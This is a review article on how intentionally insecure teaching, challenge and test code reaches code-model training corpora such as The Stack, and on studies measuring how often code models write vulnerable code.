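# Intentionally insecure example code in the training data of code models

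## What deliberately insecure code is and how a model learns from it

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs. It learns from a training corpus, a very large collection of files, much of which is source code that programmers have put on the internet. Some of that code is insecure on purpose. Security teachers build applications with many vulnerabilities for students to exploit, hacking contests use programs with a hidden flaw for players to find, and makers of security scanners use faulty programs to test their scanners. People who download this material generally know what it is, but a training corpus mixes it with everything else, so a model trained on it might suggest insecure code to programmers who never asked for any.

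### A vulnerability and its repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use. Programmers make the same kinds of mistake again and again, and MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, keeps a numbered list of them, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Number 89 is SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs put questions to a database. Suppose a shop's website looks up an item by whatever name a visitor types in. A programmer working in Python could write the lookup in either of these ways:

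```python
# by joining strings
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM items WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

# with a parameter
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM items WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

The joined version pastes the visitor's text into the command, so typing `lamp` returns the items with that name. MITRE's *CWE-89* explains what happens when the text contains a quotation mark. If the visitor types `lamp' OR 'a'='a`, the quotation mark after `lamp` ends the name early and the rest becomes part of the command. The command then selects every row where the name is "lamp" or the letter a equals itself. The second condition is always true, so the database returns the whole table. If the database accepts several commands at once, a similar input can delete its contents. In the version with a parameter, the question mark holds a place for the visitor's text, which the program passes separately. The database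 treats that text as a value whatever characters it contains.

The two versions return the same rows for an ordinary name such as `lamp`, so a programmer who tries the page with only ordinary names won't see a difference, and neither will an automated test limited to them.

MITRE's *CWE Glossary* distinguishes a weakness, a condition that could contribute to a vulnerability under certain circumstances, from a vulnerability, which someone can exploit. The joined query is a weakness wherever it appears, but if `name` can only come from a fixed list inside the program, no attacker can reach it. A few lines can look exploitable until one sees the code around them, as Black (2025) notes in *The Software Assurance Reference Dataset (SARD)*, a guide to a large collection of faulty programs at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This matters for code models because they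 often suggest a snippet that has no program around it yet. A CWE number names a type of flaw, while a particular flaw in a particular product gets a CVE identifier once it is public, as OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains.

### Kinds of insecure code in a training corpus

Intentionally insecure code contains flaws that its author put there on purpose, to teach, to test or to set a challenge. The largest examples are vulnerable-by-design applications, which are whole programs built with flaws for security training. *Teaching Web Security Through Vulnerabilities* (De Roo, 2026) compares nine of them. Juice Shop, an imitation online shop from the security non-profit OWASP, sets 111 challenges and keeps score. WebGoat, also from OWASP, teaches one type of flaw per lesson. WrongSecrets covers passwords and keys stored where they do not belong, such as in source code and configuration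 files. According to OWASP's *Vulnerable Applications*, all these applications let people practise attacks in a safe environment. OWASP also recommends Juice Shop for testing security scanners.

These are working programs, often built with frameworks that commercial sites use. In *RealVuln*, Pellew and Raza (2026) gathered 26 such projects in Python and labelled 676 vulnerabilities in them by hand. Most of the projects use Flask, a common toolkit for building websites. A single file seen outside its project can look like a file from any small company's website.

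Sometimes the file itself shows that its code is deliberately insecure. OWASP's *Vulnerable code snippets* documents comments in Juice Shop's source that begin with `vuln-code-snippet` and mark where a flawed passage starts and ends, with another marker for the vulnerable line. In other projects, the notice is in a separate file. The README of *Damn Vulnerable Web Application*, a training program written in PHP, states that the flaws are intentional and warns against putting the program on a public server. Someone who opens only one of the PHP files may not learn this. The README also mentions undocumented vulnerabilities, so the documentation does not provide a full list.

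A CTF challenge ("capture the flag") is an exercise in which players exploit a planted flaw to obtain a secret string. It may be a small program with a single flaw or a whole application such as Juice Shop, which can also run as a CTF. Black describes a set of programs from the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. These programs were designed to contain a wide variety of flaws while staying complex enough to resemble real software. Because players are meant to find the flaw themselves, a comment beside the faulty line would spoil the challenge.

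Scanner test suites go to the other extreme. The best known is Juliet, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote to find out what security scanners catch and miss. NSA's *Juliet Test Suite v1.2 for C/C++* (2012) calls such code "artificial" software, in contrast to "natural" software, which wasn't written for testing. Each case targets one type of flaw, and most also include a sound version of the same operation. The flaws are clearly labeled. A file might be named `CWE190_Integer_Overflow__char_fscanf_add_01.c`, with one function whose name ends in `bad` and another in `good`. Comments in capitals mark the faulty line.

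Labels in the Juliet test suite are not always next to the flaw they describe. A copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *juliet test suite c 1 3*, sets good and bad versions of functions side by side. In one pair, the two functions differ only in name, and both contain a comment with the word "FLAW" that warns of a potential flaw. The actual mistake, a block of memory one character too short, is in a different file. Anyone who took the comment as proof of a flaw would wrongly classify the good version as insecure.

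Some intentionally insecure code has no visible label. Black reports that engineers inserted thousands of small flaws into full-sized applications, such as the database PostgreSQL, for a US intelligence research programme called STONESOUP. Nearly all of the resulting code is real software. The inserted flaws were unrelated to what the surrounding program did, and according to a NIST report that Black quotes, they were unlike the bugs that real programmers make.

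Unlike a deliberately insecure teaching project, a flawed tutorial contains code that is insecure by mistake and that its author presents as correct. Paragon Initiative Enterprises, a security firm, complains in its guide to SQL injection that much of the advice online is outdated and often dangerous, particularly in old blog posts that rank high in search engines. This is a practitioner's complaint rather than a measurement. In a teaching project, any surrounding text warns the reader against the insecure code, whereas the text of a flawed tutorial recommends it.

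Good documentation can come close to the same result by accident. For years, Python's manual showed a joined query under the comment "Never do this -- insecure!", followed by the safe version. Mor (2016), in *sqlite documentation bug*, objected that a reader who only glanced at the page might copy the wrong one, and wanted the manual to show only secure code. The maintainers later rewrote the passage in Python's *Improve sqlite3 injection attack example* to explain what an attacker would do. OpenStack's *Parameterize Database Queries*, a guideline for developers of that cloud software, puts its warning above the code, in the heading "Incorrect" and a sentence on why the example is unsafe, so someone who copies only the code block loses the warning.

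Everything else is ordinary insecure code, from normal projects whose developers did not intend the flaw. It therefore has no cue of intent, and often nobody knows the flaw is there. NIST staff once traced 228 publicly reported vulnerabilities to the responsible source code in programs such as Chrome, Wireshark and WordPress, but they could do so only because someone had already found and reported the flaws. For open-source software in general, Black writes, "we don't know all of the bugs".

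This last kind is the main complication for the subject. A model that builds SQL queries by joining strings might have learned to do so from Damn Vulnerable Web Application, from a bad blog post, or from the many websites whose developers were simply careless, and its output would look the same in each case.

### What next-token prediction rewards

A language model handles text as tokens, short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a quotation mark. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Over a file with tokens x₁ to xₙ, training tries to reduce this quantity, the loss:

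loss = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)]

The training loss has no term for security. The model lowers its loss by predicting whatever comes next in the file, whether that is a joined query or a parameter. Suppose that after a certain opening, a share q of the files in the corpus continue with the flawed version and the rest with the sound one. If the model gives the flawed version probability p, its average loss at that point is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is smallest when p = q, so the best predictor writes the flaw exactly as often as it appears after that opening in the corpus.

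A model's probabilities for the next token depend on all the text before it. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 files that, apart from one comment, are alike up to the token that determines whether a query is flawed. Of these, 100 come from teaching projects, and all are flawed and labelled as such in a comment near the top. The other 900 come from ordinary projects, and 90 of them are flawed. A model that ignores the comment will give the flawed query a probability of 190 in 1,000, or 19%, in every file. A model that uses the comment will give it close to 100% in the marked files and 10% in the unmarked ones, which is what it would have learned if the teaching files had never been in the corpus.

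Using the comment also gives a lower loss than ignoring it, so training pushes the model to use it. The best argument for expecting teaching code to be harmless is that the model therefore learns to associate flaws with files labeled as insecure, and an ordinary programmer's file has no such label. The argument fails when the label is in a README outside the model's context, or when there was never a label. It also assumes that the model learns the association well enough to keep the two cases apart, which a low average loss does not guarantee.

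Research on programs that learn to detect flaws hints at what a model might learn from deliberately insecure code. Black advises great care with Juliet as training material, partly because its function names correlate so strongly with the answer that a detector may sort functions by name and learn little about flaws. The cases are also so similar in structure that they may be less varied than they appear. Relying on names is a defect in a detector, but it might do some good in a model that writes code, since a flaw the model associates with a function called `bad` is less likely to appear in one called `get_item`.

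But models can also learn something from artificial flaws like Juliet's that carries over to real programs. Arasteh and Hauser (2025), in *When Machine Learning Meets Vulnerability Discovery*, describe two detectors that were trained on Juliet and tested on 24 vulnerable functions from real software packages. The detector trained on whole functions found 2 of them, while the one trained only on the parts of each function that bear on the flaw found 17. The test was small, and it applies to code models only by analogy, since detecting a flaw in a compiled program is very different from writing one.

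Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen dataset. It often uses the same objective as pretraining, in which case the model learns from the examples in the same way. But a few hundred bad examples are a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus and may be a large part of a fine-tuning set. Developers usually add further stages that reward answers people prefer or programs that pass tests, so the finished model may write flaws at a different rate from the one in its corpus. However, if a test uses only ordinary names, a database query built by joining strings would pass it just as a safe query would, and both would be rewarded.

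### Measuring insecure output

The relevant measure is the insecure-suggestion rate, the share of a model's outputs that contain a vulnerability when the user did not ask for one. To identify vulnerable outputs among thousands, researchers commonly use a static analyser, such as Bandit, Semgrep or CodeQL, which looks for flaws without running the program. A simple rule flags any database command that a program assembles by joining strings. More elaborate tools trace a visitor's text from where it enters the program to where the database receives it.

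According to MITRE, such an analyser may raise a false alarm because it does not detect that a program has already checked its input properly. It may also miss a real flaw when the command reaches the database through a custom function or an outside library. Pellew and Raza labelled 120 passages of safe code that look dangerous, to see which tools would wrongly flag them. One is a login function that looks open to injection because it passes the user's text to a database library, but the library adds the parameters itself. An insecure-suggestion rate from an analyser therefore includes both kinds of error.

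Researchers use the word "contamination" for two unrelated problems. Here it means bad examples in training data. In work on benchmarks it usually means that test questions have leaked into the training data, so a model scores well by remembering the answers. Pellew and Raza are concerned with the fairness of a test when they mention "data contamination." They note that people wrote all 26 projects before code-writing models were common, so the models under test are unlikely to have written them, though the models may still have seen the projects in training. The same public repository can be a contaminant in both senses.

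### The comparison that would settle the question

Researchers could measure the effect of intentionally insecure code by training two models in exactly the same way, on corpora that differ only in whether they include it, and comparing how often each model suggests insecure code in response to the same ordinary programming requests. If the model trained with the insecure examples produces more flaws, the examples caused the increase. If the rates are equal, either the model has learned to keep the examples separate from ordinary code or there were too few of them to matter. The rate could even be lower with the examples, since insecure code that is clearly marked and shown beside its fix might help a model learn the difference.

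It is hard to make two corpora differ only in their deliberately insecure code. Removing Juliet also removes its sound functions, and removing WebGoat also removes its explanations of how to avoid each flaw. The removed material has to be replaced, or one model trains on less code than the other. If the replacement is especially careful code, the comparison measures the effect of that code instead. Both models also need several training runs, because two runs on the same data do not produce identical models. Analyser errors would matter less than usual because they affect the results for both models, unless the change of corpus also changes the style of the generated code in a way that the analyser handles differently.

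Pretraining a large model even once is expensive. A cheaper substitute is to fine-tune two copies of an existing model, one with insecure examples and one without. This shows how a concentrated set of insecure examples affects an already pretrained model. If that model's pretraining corpus came from the public internet, it probably already included the teaching code.

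## How teaching and challenge code reaches training corpora, and how much insecure code they hold

Most companies that train code models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check whether it includes a particular training application. The main exception is The Stack, a series of open datasets of source code from GitHub, where most open-source programmers publish their projects. BigCode, a collaboration between Hugging Face, the software company ServiceNow and many volunteers, released the first version in 2022 and the second in 2024. Hugging Face released a third in 2026. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the series as the most influential resource for pretraining code models. BigCode trained its own StarCoder models on it, and Nvidia and JetBrains have also used it, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*,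 a news report on the third version.

The published descriptions of these datasets mention no step for finding intentionally insecure code. Steps with other purposes, such as respecting copyright and removing duplicates, determine whether such code gets in and whether anything still marks it as insecure.

### Collecting the repositories

A GitHub repository is a folder of files together with the history of changes to them. Other users can star a repository to show interest, or fork it to make their own copy. Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) built the first version of *The Stack* by collecting the names of all repositories that appeared in a log of public GitHub activity between January 2015 and March 2022. They collected 220.92 million names and were able to download 137.36 million of the repositories. They mention no minimum number of stars and no rule against forks, so a vulnerable-by-design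 application and its students' copies would pass this step. A handful of repositories were excluded because they set off a security tool during the download.

For The Stack v2, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues used the September 2023 snapshot of Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code (*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, 2024). They kept only the latest state of each repository's main branch and merged repositories with identical contents. An up-to-date, unmodified fork of Juice Shop therefore merges with the original, but a fork in which a student has changed one file counts as a separate repository. If a teacher keeps the repaired version of an exercise on a second branch, the dataset includes only the version on the main branch.

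For the third version, Hugging Face crawled GitHub directly in August 2025 and downloaded forks only if they had at least five stars. This rule probably excludes most students' copies. Damn Vulnerable Bank, a training app for Android, has 169 forks according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub topics*, an index of open-source projects, and few of them probably have five stars.

Topic tags, the keywords that owners attach to their repositories, would be the easiest way to recognise a teaching project. GitHub's page for the tag "vulnerable", for example, includes a collection of Java test cases for 112 types of weakness. But the tags are lost when the files leave GitHub. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack*, the first version stores each file with its path, its repository's name and licences, and counts of stars, forks and issues. The third version also records whether a repository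 is a fork and, if so, of which project. Neither has a field for tags or for the repository's description, and Lozhkov and colleagues don't mention tags for the second version.

### The licence check

All three versions accept code under permissive licences, such as MIT, which put few conditions on reuse. They exclude code under copyleft licences, such as the GPL, which require people who distribute a modified version to keep the same terms. Juice Shop is therefore eligible because it has an MIT licence, but Damn Vulnerable Web Application's own repository is excluded because it is under the GPL.

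The two versions of The Stack treat repositories with no licence differently. Kocetkov and colleagues, who built the first, found no licence for 82% of the repositories they downloaded and excluded them. Lozhkov and colleagues, who built the second, kept unlicensed files. This change probably let in a lot of challenge and teaching code, since students who upload coursework and teams that publish last year's CTF challenges may not think to add a licence. Some later users have removed the unlicensed code again. Hugging Face's *Stack V2*, a reduced copy of the second version made for the Common Pile corpus, contains only openly licensed repositories.

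Copyleft teaching code can still get in through copies. In the first version of The Stack, a file counts as permissive if at least one repository containing it has a permissive licence, so a script from Damn Vulnerable Web Application becomes eligible when someone copies it into an MIT-licensed project. In the second version, a copy without its licence file can pass as unlicensed. Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) traced copied files in The Stack v2 back to the repositories where they first appeared. In *Cracks in The Stack*, they report that about 2.9 million came from projects with restrictive licences, so the licence check often misses copies. They did not check how many of these files were teaching code.

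### Filters on single files

Lozhkov and colleagues then filtered individual files, removing those with extremely long lines, those generated by a program, and those made up mostly of data. The source files of an ordinary-looking web application pass these filters, but a CTF challenge that hides its secret string in a large block of encoded text may not, because any file with an encoded string longer than 1,024 characters is removed.

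They also ran a virus scanner, which removed 59,442 files, or 0.009% of the total. The scanner searches for known malicious programs. An online shop with an SQL injection flaw is not malicious, because it does no harm until someone attacks it. The first version did not get a full malware scan.

One filter changes teaching code without removing it. The pipeline uses a model called StarPII to find personal information in the files, including passwords and access keys, and replaces it with placeholders. In an application such as WrongSecrets, this may remove the planted password, but the line that hardcodes it stays, so a model can still learn to hardcode passwords.

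### Near-duplicates, forks and stars

Programmers copy each other's files constantly. Of the 51.76 billion files that Kocetkov and colleagues found, only 5.28 billion were different from one another. After removing exact copies, they also looked for near-duplicates, using a measure called Jaccard similarity. It treats each file as a set of short pieces of text and divides the number of pieces that two files share by the number that occur in either:

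J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The first version treats two files as near-duplicates if J is above 0.85. The second uses a threshold of 0.7, with runs of five consecutive tokens as its pieces. Comparing every pair of files would take too long, so both use short signatures to find likely matches. In the first version, 38.6% of the permissively licensed files were near-duplicates of others, and removing them improved the models. A small model trained on the reduced Python files solved 37% of the problems in a standard programming test within 100 attempts, compared with 27% before the removal.

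This step reduces hundreds of copies of a popular training application to roughly one, so the application has much less influence on the model. But it can also remove the repaired version of a flawed file. Suppose a file contains 1,000 different five-token runs, and a student fixes its SQL injection by rewriting one line of ten tokens. This changes at most 14 runs. If all 14 change, the two files share 986 of 1,014 total runs, so J is 0.97 and the step keeps only one of them.

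Among near-duplicate files, Lozhkov and colleagues kept the one from the repository with more stars and forks, to preserve repositories as units. The third version of the dataset also ranks files by stars first. Training applications can be large, popular projects. Linux Foundation's *Vulnerable Web Applications* counts 1,446 contributors to Juice Shop and 1,097 to WebGoat, so a student's repaired copy will almost always have fewer stars than the original. The dataset then keeps the insecure file and drops the secure one. Where a Juliet test case has its flawed and sound functions in the same file, deduplication keeps or removes both.

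Whether a corpus will include any one project is hard to predict. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that a bug made the second version discard more files than its makers intended.

### What is left around the code

A file that passes all these steps may have lost most of the context that would show a human reader that its flaws are deliberate. In the first version of the dataset, every file is a separate entry. The dataset includes Markdown, the usual format for READMEs, but nothing places a README next to the code it describes. The repository's name and the file's path are in separate fields, which developers can add to the training text or leave out. According to Lozhkov and colleagues, the first StarCoder model trained on random files joined together, so a script from a security training application could appear between two files from unrelated projects.

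StarCoder2 was trained on whole repositories, with their files in random order. Half the time, Lozhkov and colleagues put the repository's name at the top and each file's path above its code. The rest of the time, they left both out so that the model would also learn to work without them. The code's purpose would be obvious from a path such as `CWE190_Integer_Overflow__char_fscanf_add_01.c` but not from `routes/login.js`.

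Keeping each repository's files together helps small projects more than large ones. StarCoder2 first trained on windows of about 4,000 tokens. A 2,000-token CTF challenge can fit in one window with its README, which will come before any given code file about half the time. A 200,000-token training application fills 50 windows, so its README has roughly a 1 in 50 chance of sharing a window with a given file. The README can affect the model's predictions for that file only if it also comes first, which lowers the chance to about 1%. In a later stage, with windows of about 16,000 tokens, the chance is still only about 4%. Comments inside the file, such as the markers in Juice Shop's source, are therefore the most dependable cue, since they stay next to the code at every step.

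Flawed tutorials can also enter training corpora from sources other than code repositories. Lozhkov and colleagues supplemented repositories with programming blogs and tutorials from web crawls, 3,541 free programming books and about 11 million Stack Overflow questions with their answers. They filtered the Stack Overflow material by whether an answer matched its question, so an insecure answer could pass.

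### Known vulnerabilities in The Stack v2

The most detailed count of insecure code in The Stack v2 covers flaws that someone has since fixed. Jahanshahi and Mockus used World of Code, a research archive of nearly all public repositories and their full histories. Git, which most programmers use to record changes, computes a fingerprint called a hash from the contents of each version of a file. Identical files have the same hash in every repository, so researchers can trace where a file came from by comparing hashes instead of files.

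Jahanshahi and Mockus looked up each file's hash in World of Code and searched all repositories for commits that had replaced that version of the file with a newer one. They counted the older version as buggy if the commit message contained a word such as "fix", "bug" or "patch", and as vulnerable if it contained a CVE identifier. They did this for the full dataset and for a filtered version limited to 17 common programming languages.

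| | Full version | Filtered version |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct files | 582.9 million | 87.2 million |
| Files with a newer version | 17.3% | 10.2% |
| Of those, files changed by a bug fix | 17.3% | 14.4% |
| Files copied between projects | 15.5% | 11.3% |
| Of those, files with the wrong origin on record | 67.4% | 61.8% |

In the filtered version, 19,944 files (about one in 4,400) had a later fix for a known vulnerability, and the fixes mentioned 6,947 different CVEs. The dataset takes only the latest state of each repository, but it still contains these old versions because other projects copied the files and never updated them. Many of the newer versions had been available for years, and the median date of the updates was June 2020.

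The count of vulnerable files can be too low or too high. It leaves out flaws that nobody has found and those repaired in commits whose messages don't give a CVE number. It can also include harmless files that were changed in the same commit as a repair. Jahanshahi and Mockus checked 20 of the supposed bug fixes by hand, and three were not clearly fixes.

Some of the percentages are also approximate, because the figures for newer versions and bug fixes come from samples of one in 128. The bug-fix sample consists of commits, so files that many projects have changed are more likely to be in it. The filtered list should have been a subset of the full one but overlapped with it by only 26%, so the differences between the columns don't reflect filtering alone.

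Jahanshahi and Mockus propose replacing old files in a training corpus with their newer versions. A program could do this using the files' hashes, and repeat it whenever World of Code is updated. This makes sense for ordinary software because maintainers try to remove flaws, so the latest version is usually the safest one available, though a fix occasionally introduces a new bug.

The method can't be relied on to repair intentionally insecure code, because the code's maintainers want to keep the flaw. WebGoat's developers might fix a broken button or an unclear hint in a lesson on SQL injection, but the newer version is still open to SQL injection. A CTF challenge may never change after its organisers publish it, which would put it among the 58% of files in the full dataset that nobody ever modified and that have no newer version to substitute. Commit messages can also mislead, since "add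 exercise" followed by a CVE number would count as a repair even though the commit adds a flaw.

The one exception arises because World of Code links versions across repositories. If a student repairs a training application as homework, the repaired file becomes a possible replacement for the original. Every later insecure version from the project itself is also a possible replacement, and the method provides no way to tell which is better.

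The wrong origins matter even more for anyone who searches repository names to find teaching code. For about two thirds of copied files, the dataset lists a different repository from the one where the file first appeared, so a flawed lesson from WebGoat could be listed under someone's portfolio repository.

Jahanshahi and Mockus did not train a model. They assume that flaws in training data affect a model's output, and acknowledge that direct evidence for this was lacking.

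### Passwords and keys in Common Crawl

Code also reaches language models through general web crawls such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many model developers use. Truffle Security, which sells tools for finding leaked passwords and keys, scanned the December 2024 edition, which has 2.67 billion pages. *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) reports 11,908 different passwords and keys that still worked, on 2.76 million pages (about one in 970). Most appeared on more than one page, and one key appeared 57,029 times.

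The company has a commercial interest in the problem looking serious, and it used its own scanner. Still, the main number is fairly solid, because the scanner counted a secret only if it could be used to log in to its service. The title goes further than the data, since Leon examined Common Crawl and did not have access to DeepSeek's training set. The scan also covered complete web pages, including their HTML and JavaScript, where site developers had left nearly 1,500 different keys for the mailing service Mailchimp. Developers of language models often extract only the readable text from a page, which would remove many of these keys before training.

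The scan is a poor measure of deliberately insecure examples because it counted only working secrets, which excludes the made-up password in a lesson. Leon notes that strings that only look like secrets are far more common than working ones, and that a model can't distinguish the two during training. A fake password can therefore teach a model to write passwords into source code as well as a real one can. Leon thinks this exposure probably contributes to models suggesting hardcoded passwords, but did not test it.

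### How much of the insecure code is deliberate

Nobody appears to have published a count of vulnerable-by-design applications or CTF challenges in The Stack or any other named corpus. Jahanshahi and Mockus counted flaws that someone had repaired, and Truffle Security counted real leaks, so their numbers mostly measure ordinary insecure code and can't substitute for such a count. Static analysers would also flag unreported flaws in a corpus, along with false alarms, but they can't distinguish deliberate flaws from accidental ones.

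Published collections give a rough idea of how much material exists. Pellew and Raza found 26 suitable Python applications on GitHub, but they left out single-file scripts and looked for projects with types of flaw they had too few of. In *CTF Archive*, Gupta, Gabani and colleagues (2026) describe a public GitHub repository with more than 650 challenges from over a decade of contests. They add that many organisers also publish their own past challenges on GitHub. These figures count what the researchers chose to collect, so they are not estimates of how many such projects exist or how many are in a training corpus.

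Teaching and challenge code probably makes up a tiny share of training corpora overall. If there were 10,000 such repositories, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would be one in 22,400 of the 224 million repositories in the full version of The Stack v3. But a model's predictions depend on training examples from similar contexts, and teaching code is concentrated in a few of them. It often covers login forms, file uploads and database searches, but rarely sorting a list or drawing a chart. In the contexts it covers often, its share of the examples could be many times higher than its share of the corpus.

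The Stack v3 makes a proper count of intentionally insecure code more feasible. According to Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, the full version of the dataset gives every file's repository name and path, lists all the repositories that contain an identical copy, and assigns near-duplicates a common number. A researcher could therefore start from known security-training applications and find their copies under other names.

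## What the flaws in model-written code reveal about training data

Nobody has counted the deliberately insecure code in a training corpus, so researchers have mostly studied the flaws in a model's output and tried to infer where the model might have learned them. Flawed output is easy to collect but hard to trace to a source, because insecure training data is only one of several reasons a model can leave out a security check.

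### Insecure output from Codex to the models of 2026

OpenAI ran one of the first tests in 2021, on Codex, the model behind the original GitHub Copilot coding assistant. Its researchers expected insecure output because Codex had learned from large amounts of untrusted public code. They asked it for code that sets up encryption and checked for two choices that cryptographers agree are wrong: RSA keys shorter than 2,048 bits, and a mode of the AES cipher called ECB, which turns identical blocks of data into identical blocks of ciphertext. In about 30,000 samples from five prompts, Codex often made these choices, and larger versions were not clearly better than smaller ones. One possible source is old code, since a key length that was acceptable when someone published a program may be too short today.

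Soon afterwards, Pearce and colleagues tested Copilot on scenarios covering 18 types of weakness. About 40% of the resulting code was vulnerable, according to *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (Yan, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025). Pearce and colleagues built their scenarios around high-risk weaknesses, so this is not a rate for everyday programming. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of the field, describes a related test in which Asare and colleagues had Copilot write code in situations where human developers had introduced a flaw into a C or C++ program. Copilot reproduced the flaw more often than the fix, though less consistently than a human developer would.

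Newer models still write a lot of insecure code. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding agents, which are models that write, run and revise code on their own. It had them rebuild missing functions, files or large parts of programs from descriptions that never mentioned security, then attacked the results with hidden tests. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) also attacked the generated code, but asked for single functions. *SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checked Python code with the static analyser Semgrep. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) used a tool from its authors' own company.

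| | Models | Tasks | Test for flaws | Insecure output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Six agents, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Functions, files and large parts of programs in seven languages | Attacks on the running program | 56–75% working but insecure |
| Santos de Moura and colleagues | Newest large models of seven companies | Single functions in five languages | Attacks on the running program | 13–28% working but insecure |
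| Einstein and colleagues | Recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Python tasks with a request for secure code | Semgrep | 23% flagged |
| Blain and Noiseux | Seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Security-sensitive tasks in C, C++ and Python | Pattern rules and a formal solver | 48–62% flagged |

Much of the variation comes from differences between the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working but insecure code in 64% of the tasks set by Wu and colleagues and in 13% of those used by Santos de Moura and colleagues. Wu and colleagues took all their tasks from real vulnerabilities and favoured those whose repair had touched many files and lines. Einstein and colleagues kept only requests that had already led a model to write flawed code, so their 23% is not a base rate either.

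Results for the same language can also conflict. *The Language of Security* (2026) reports flaws in 37–41% of the Python programs that three open models wrote, but in only about 1% of their C programs. In the test by Santos de Moura and colleagues, C had the highest rate of insecure code in 27 of 32 models, and Python was among the safest languages. So a difference between two models tested in separate studies can't be attributed to their training data.

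Comparisons within a single test are more informative. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested three versions of each company's models, and each company's newest version wrote code that was both working and secure more often than its first. The share of OpenAI models' code that worked but was insecure fell from 30% with GPT-4o (May 2024) to 13% with GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026). Public code is unlikely to have become that much safer in two years, so OpenAI probably changed something else, such as which code it selects for training or what it rewards afterwards. Some of the improvement may also not be real, because the tasks are older than most of the models, which may have seen them in training.

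Models from the seven companies hardly improved on two flaws. Both come from leaving line breaks in a visitor's text, one when the program writes the text to a log and the other when it puts the text in the header of a web reply. The only real exception was OpenAI's GPT-5, which avoided the header flaw in more than half of its working programs. The companies presumably train on much of the same public code, and a common gap in that code would explain why their models share the omission. But few users ask for line breaks to be removed, and a program works without this step, so the models might leave it out whatever their training data contained.

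### Missing checks in C programs

Blain and Noiseux, who founded the security company Cobalt AI, claim most directly that training data causes these flaws. They gave seven models 500 requests each, split evenly among five areas of programming, and their tool flagged 55.8% of the 3,500 programs. The rate was highest for integer arithmetic, at 87%.

One typical flaw, which appeared in code from all seven models, concerns memory. A C program that wants to store n whole numbers of four bytes each has to ask for n × 4 bytes. If the computer represents sizes with 32 bits, it can't hold a number of 2³² or more, and a larger result wraps around and starts again from zero. Suppose n is 2³⁰ + 1:

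n × 4 = 2³² + 4, which wraps around to 4

The program receives four bytes, enough for one number, and then writes more than a billion numbers over whatever comes next in memory. A programmer only has to check n before the multiplication to prevent this.

The company's tool, COBALT, first looks for suspicious patterns. Where it can, it then translates the suspected flaw into a formula for Z3, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Here the formula is n × 4 < n in 32-bit arithmetic, and Z3 finds an n that satisfies it. Z3 found values that satisfied the formulas for 1,055 flaws. The rest of the flagged programs, a little under half, only matched a pattern.

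Blain and Noiseux call the 1,055 flaws proven, but the proof assumes that sizes have 32 bits and that n can take any value. Most current computers use 64 bits for sizes, and on them the same line tries to allocate slightly more than 4 GiB, which is the right amount. The rest of the program might also never let n become so large, in which case the line is a weakness but not a vulnerability. Blain and Noiseux tried to exploit seven flaws they had selected and succeeded with six: four memory errors, one weakly protected password and one SQL injection.

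The company also has an interest in the result. On an earlier set of 250 programs, COBALT flagged 162, while Semgrep and Bandit together flagged 19. CodeQL found none of the 90 flaws that Z3 had confirmed in that set. Blain and Noiseux conclude that the other tools can't detect this kind of overflow. That may be true, but another toolmaker could reasonably decide not to report an unchecked multiplication that causes no harm on most machines.

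They ran two further experiments on the earlier set of 50 requests to each of five models. When they added instructions to follow good security practice and guard against overflow, the share of flagged programs fell from 64.8% to 60.8%, but memory flaws remained about as common. They then showed each model the programs in which Z3 had confirmed a flaw and asked for a security review. The models recognised 70 of 89, but because all of these programs were flawed, a model that flagged any code it was shown would have scored 89.

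Blain and Noiseux infer from these results that the models leave out the check because they learned from C code on the internet, which they say overwhelmingly lacks it. They did not measure this in any corpus. An open dataset such as The Stack could be used to count how often programmers check a size before multiplying it, and that rate could be compared with a model's. If the two rates were close in similar programs, the explanation would be much stronger. If the model left out the check much more often than people do, there would have to be some other cause.

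Their main argument is that even an explicit instruction did not reduce the memory flaws. But a model might also omit the check despite the instruction because it is rarely needed on a 64-bit machine. Another part of their explanation is that the models have come to regard the unchecked version as correct, but in the review experiment the same models usually identified it as a flaw. That result is compatible with plain imitation, since a model trained to predict the next token writes what programmers usually write, whether or not it can also identify the code as unsafe.

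If Blain and Noiseux are right about the cause, the flaw comes from ordinary insecure code, since most programmers who leave out this check are not writing teaching examples.

### Flaws that agents remember

Wu and colleagues found more specific signs of training data. Their security experts read 120 failed attempts, 20 from each agent, to find out what had gone wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including its vulnerability. Claude Fable 5 did this word for word more often than any other agent. The researchers had removed the original code, its history and any compiled copies, and the agents had no internet access, so training is the only plausible source for a long passage that matches the original exactly.

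One task came from libheif, a library for reading image files. The agents had to write a function that follows a chain of references from one image to another. Five of them handled images with no references. GPT-5.6 Sol did not, and its version was structured like the original vulnerable code and crashed on malformed images. A single missing check could be a coincidence, so the word-for-word copies are better evidence.

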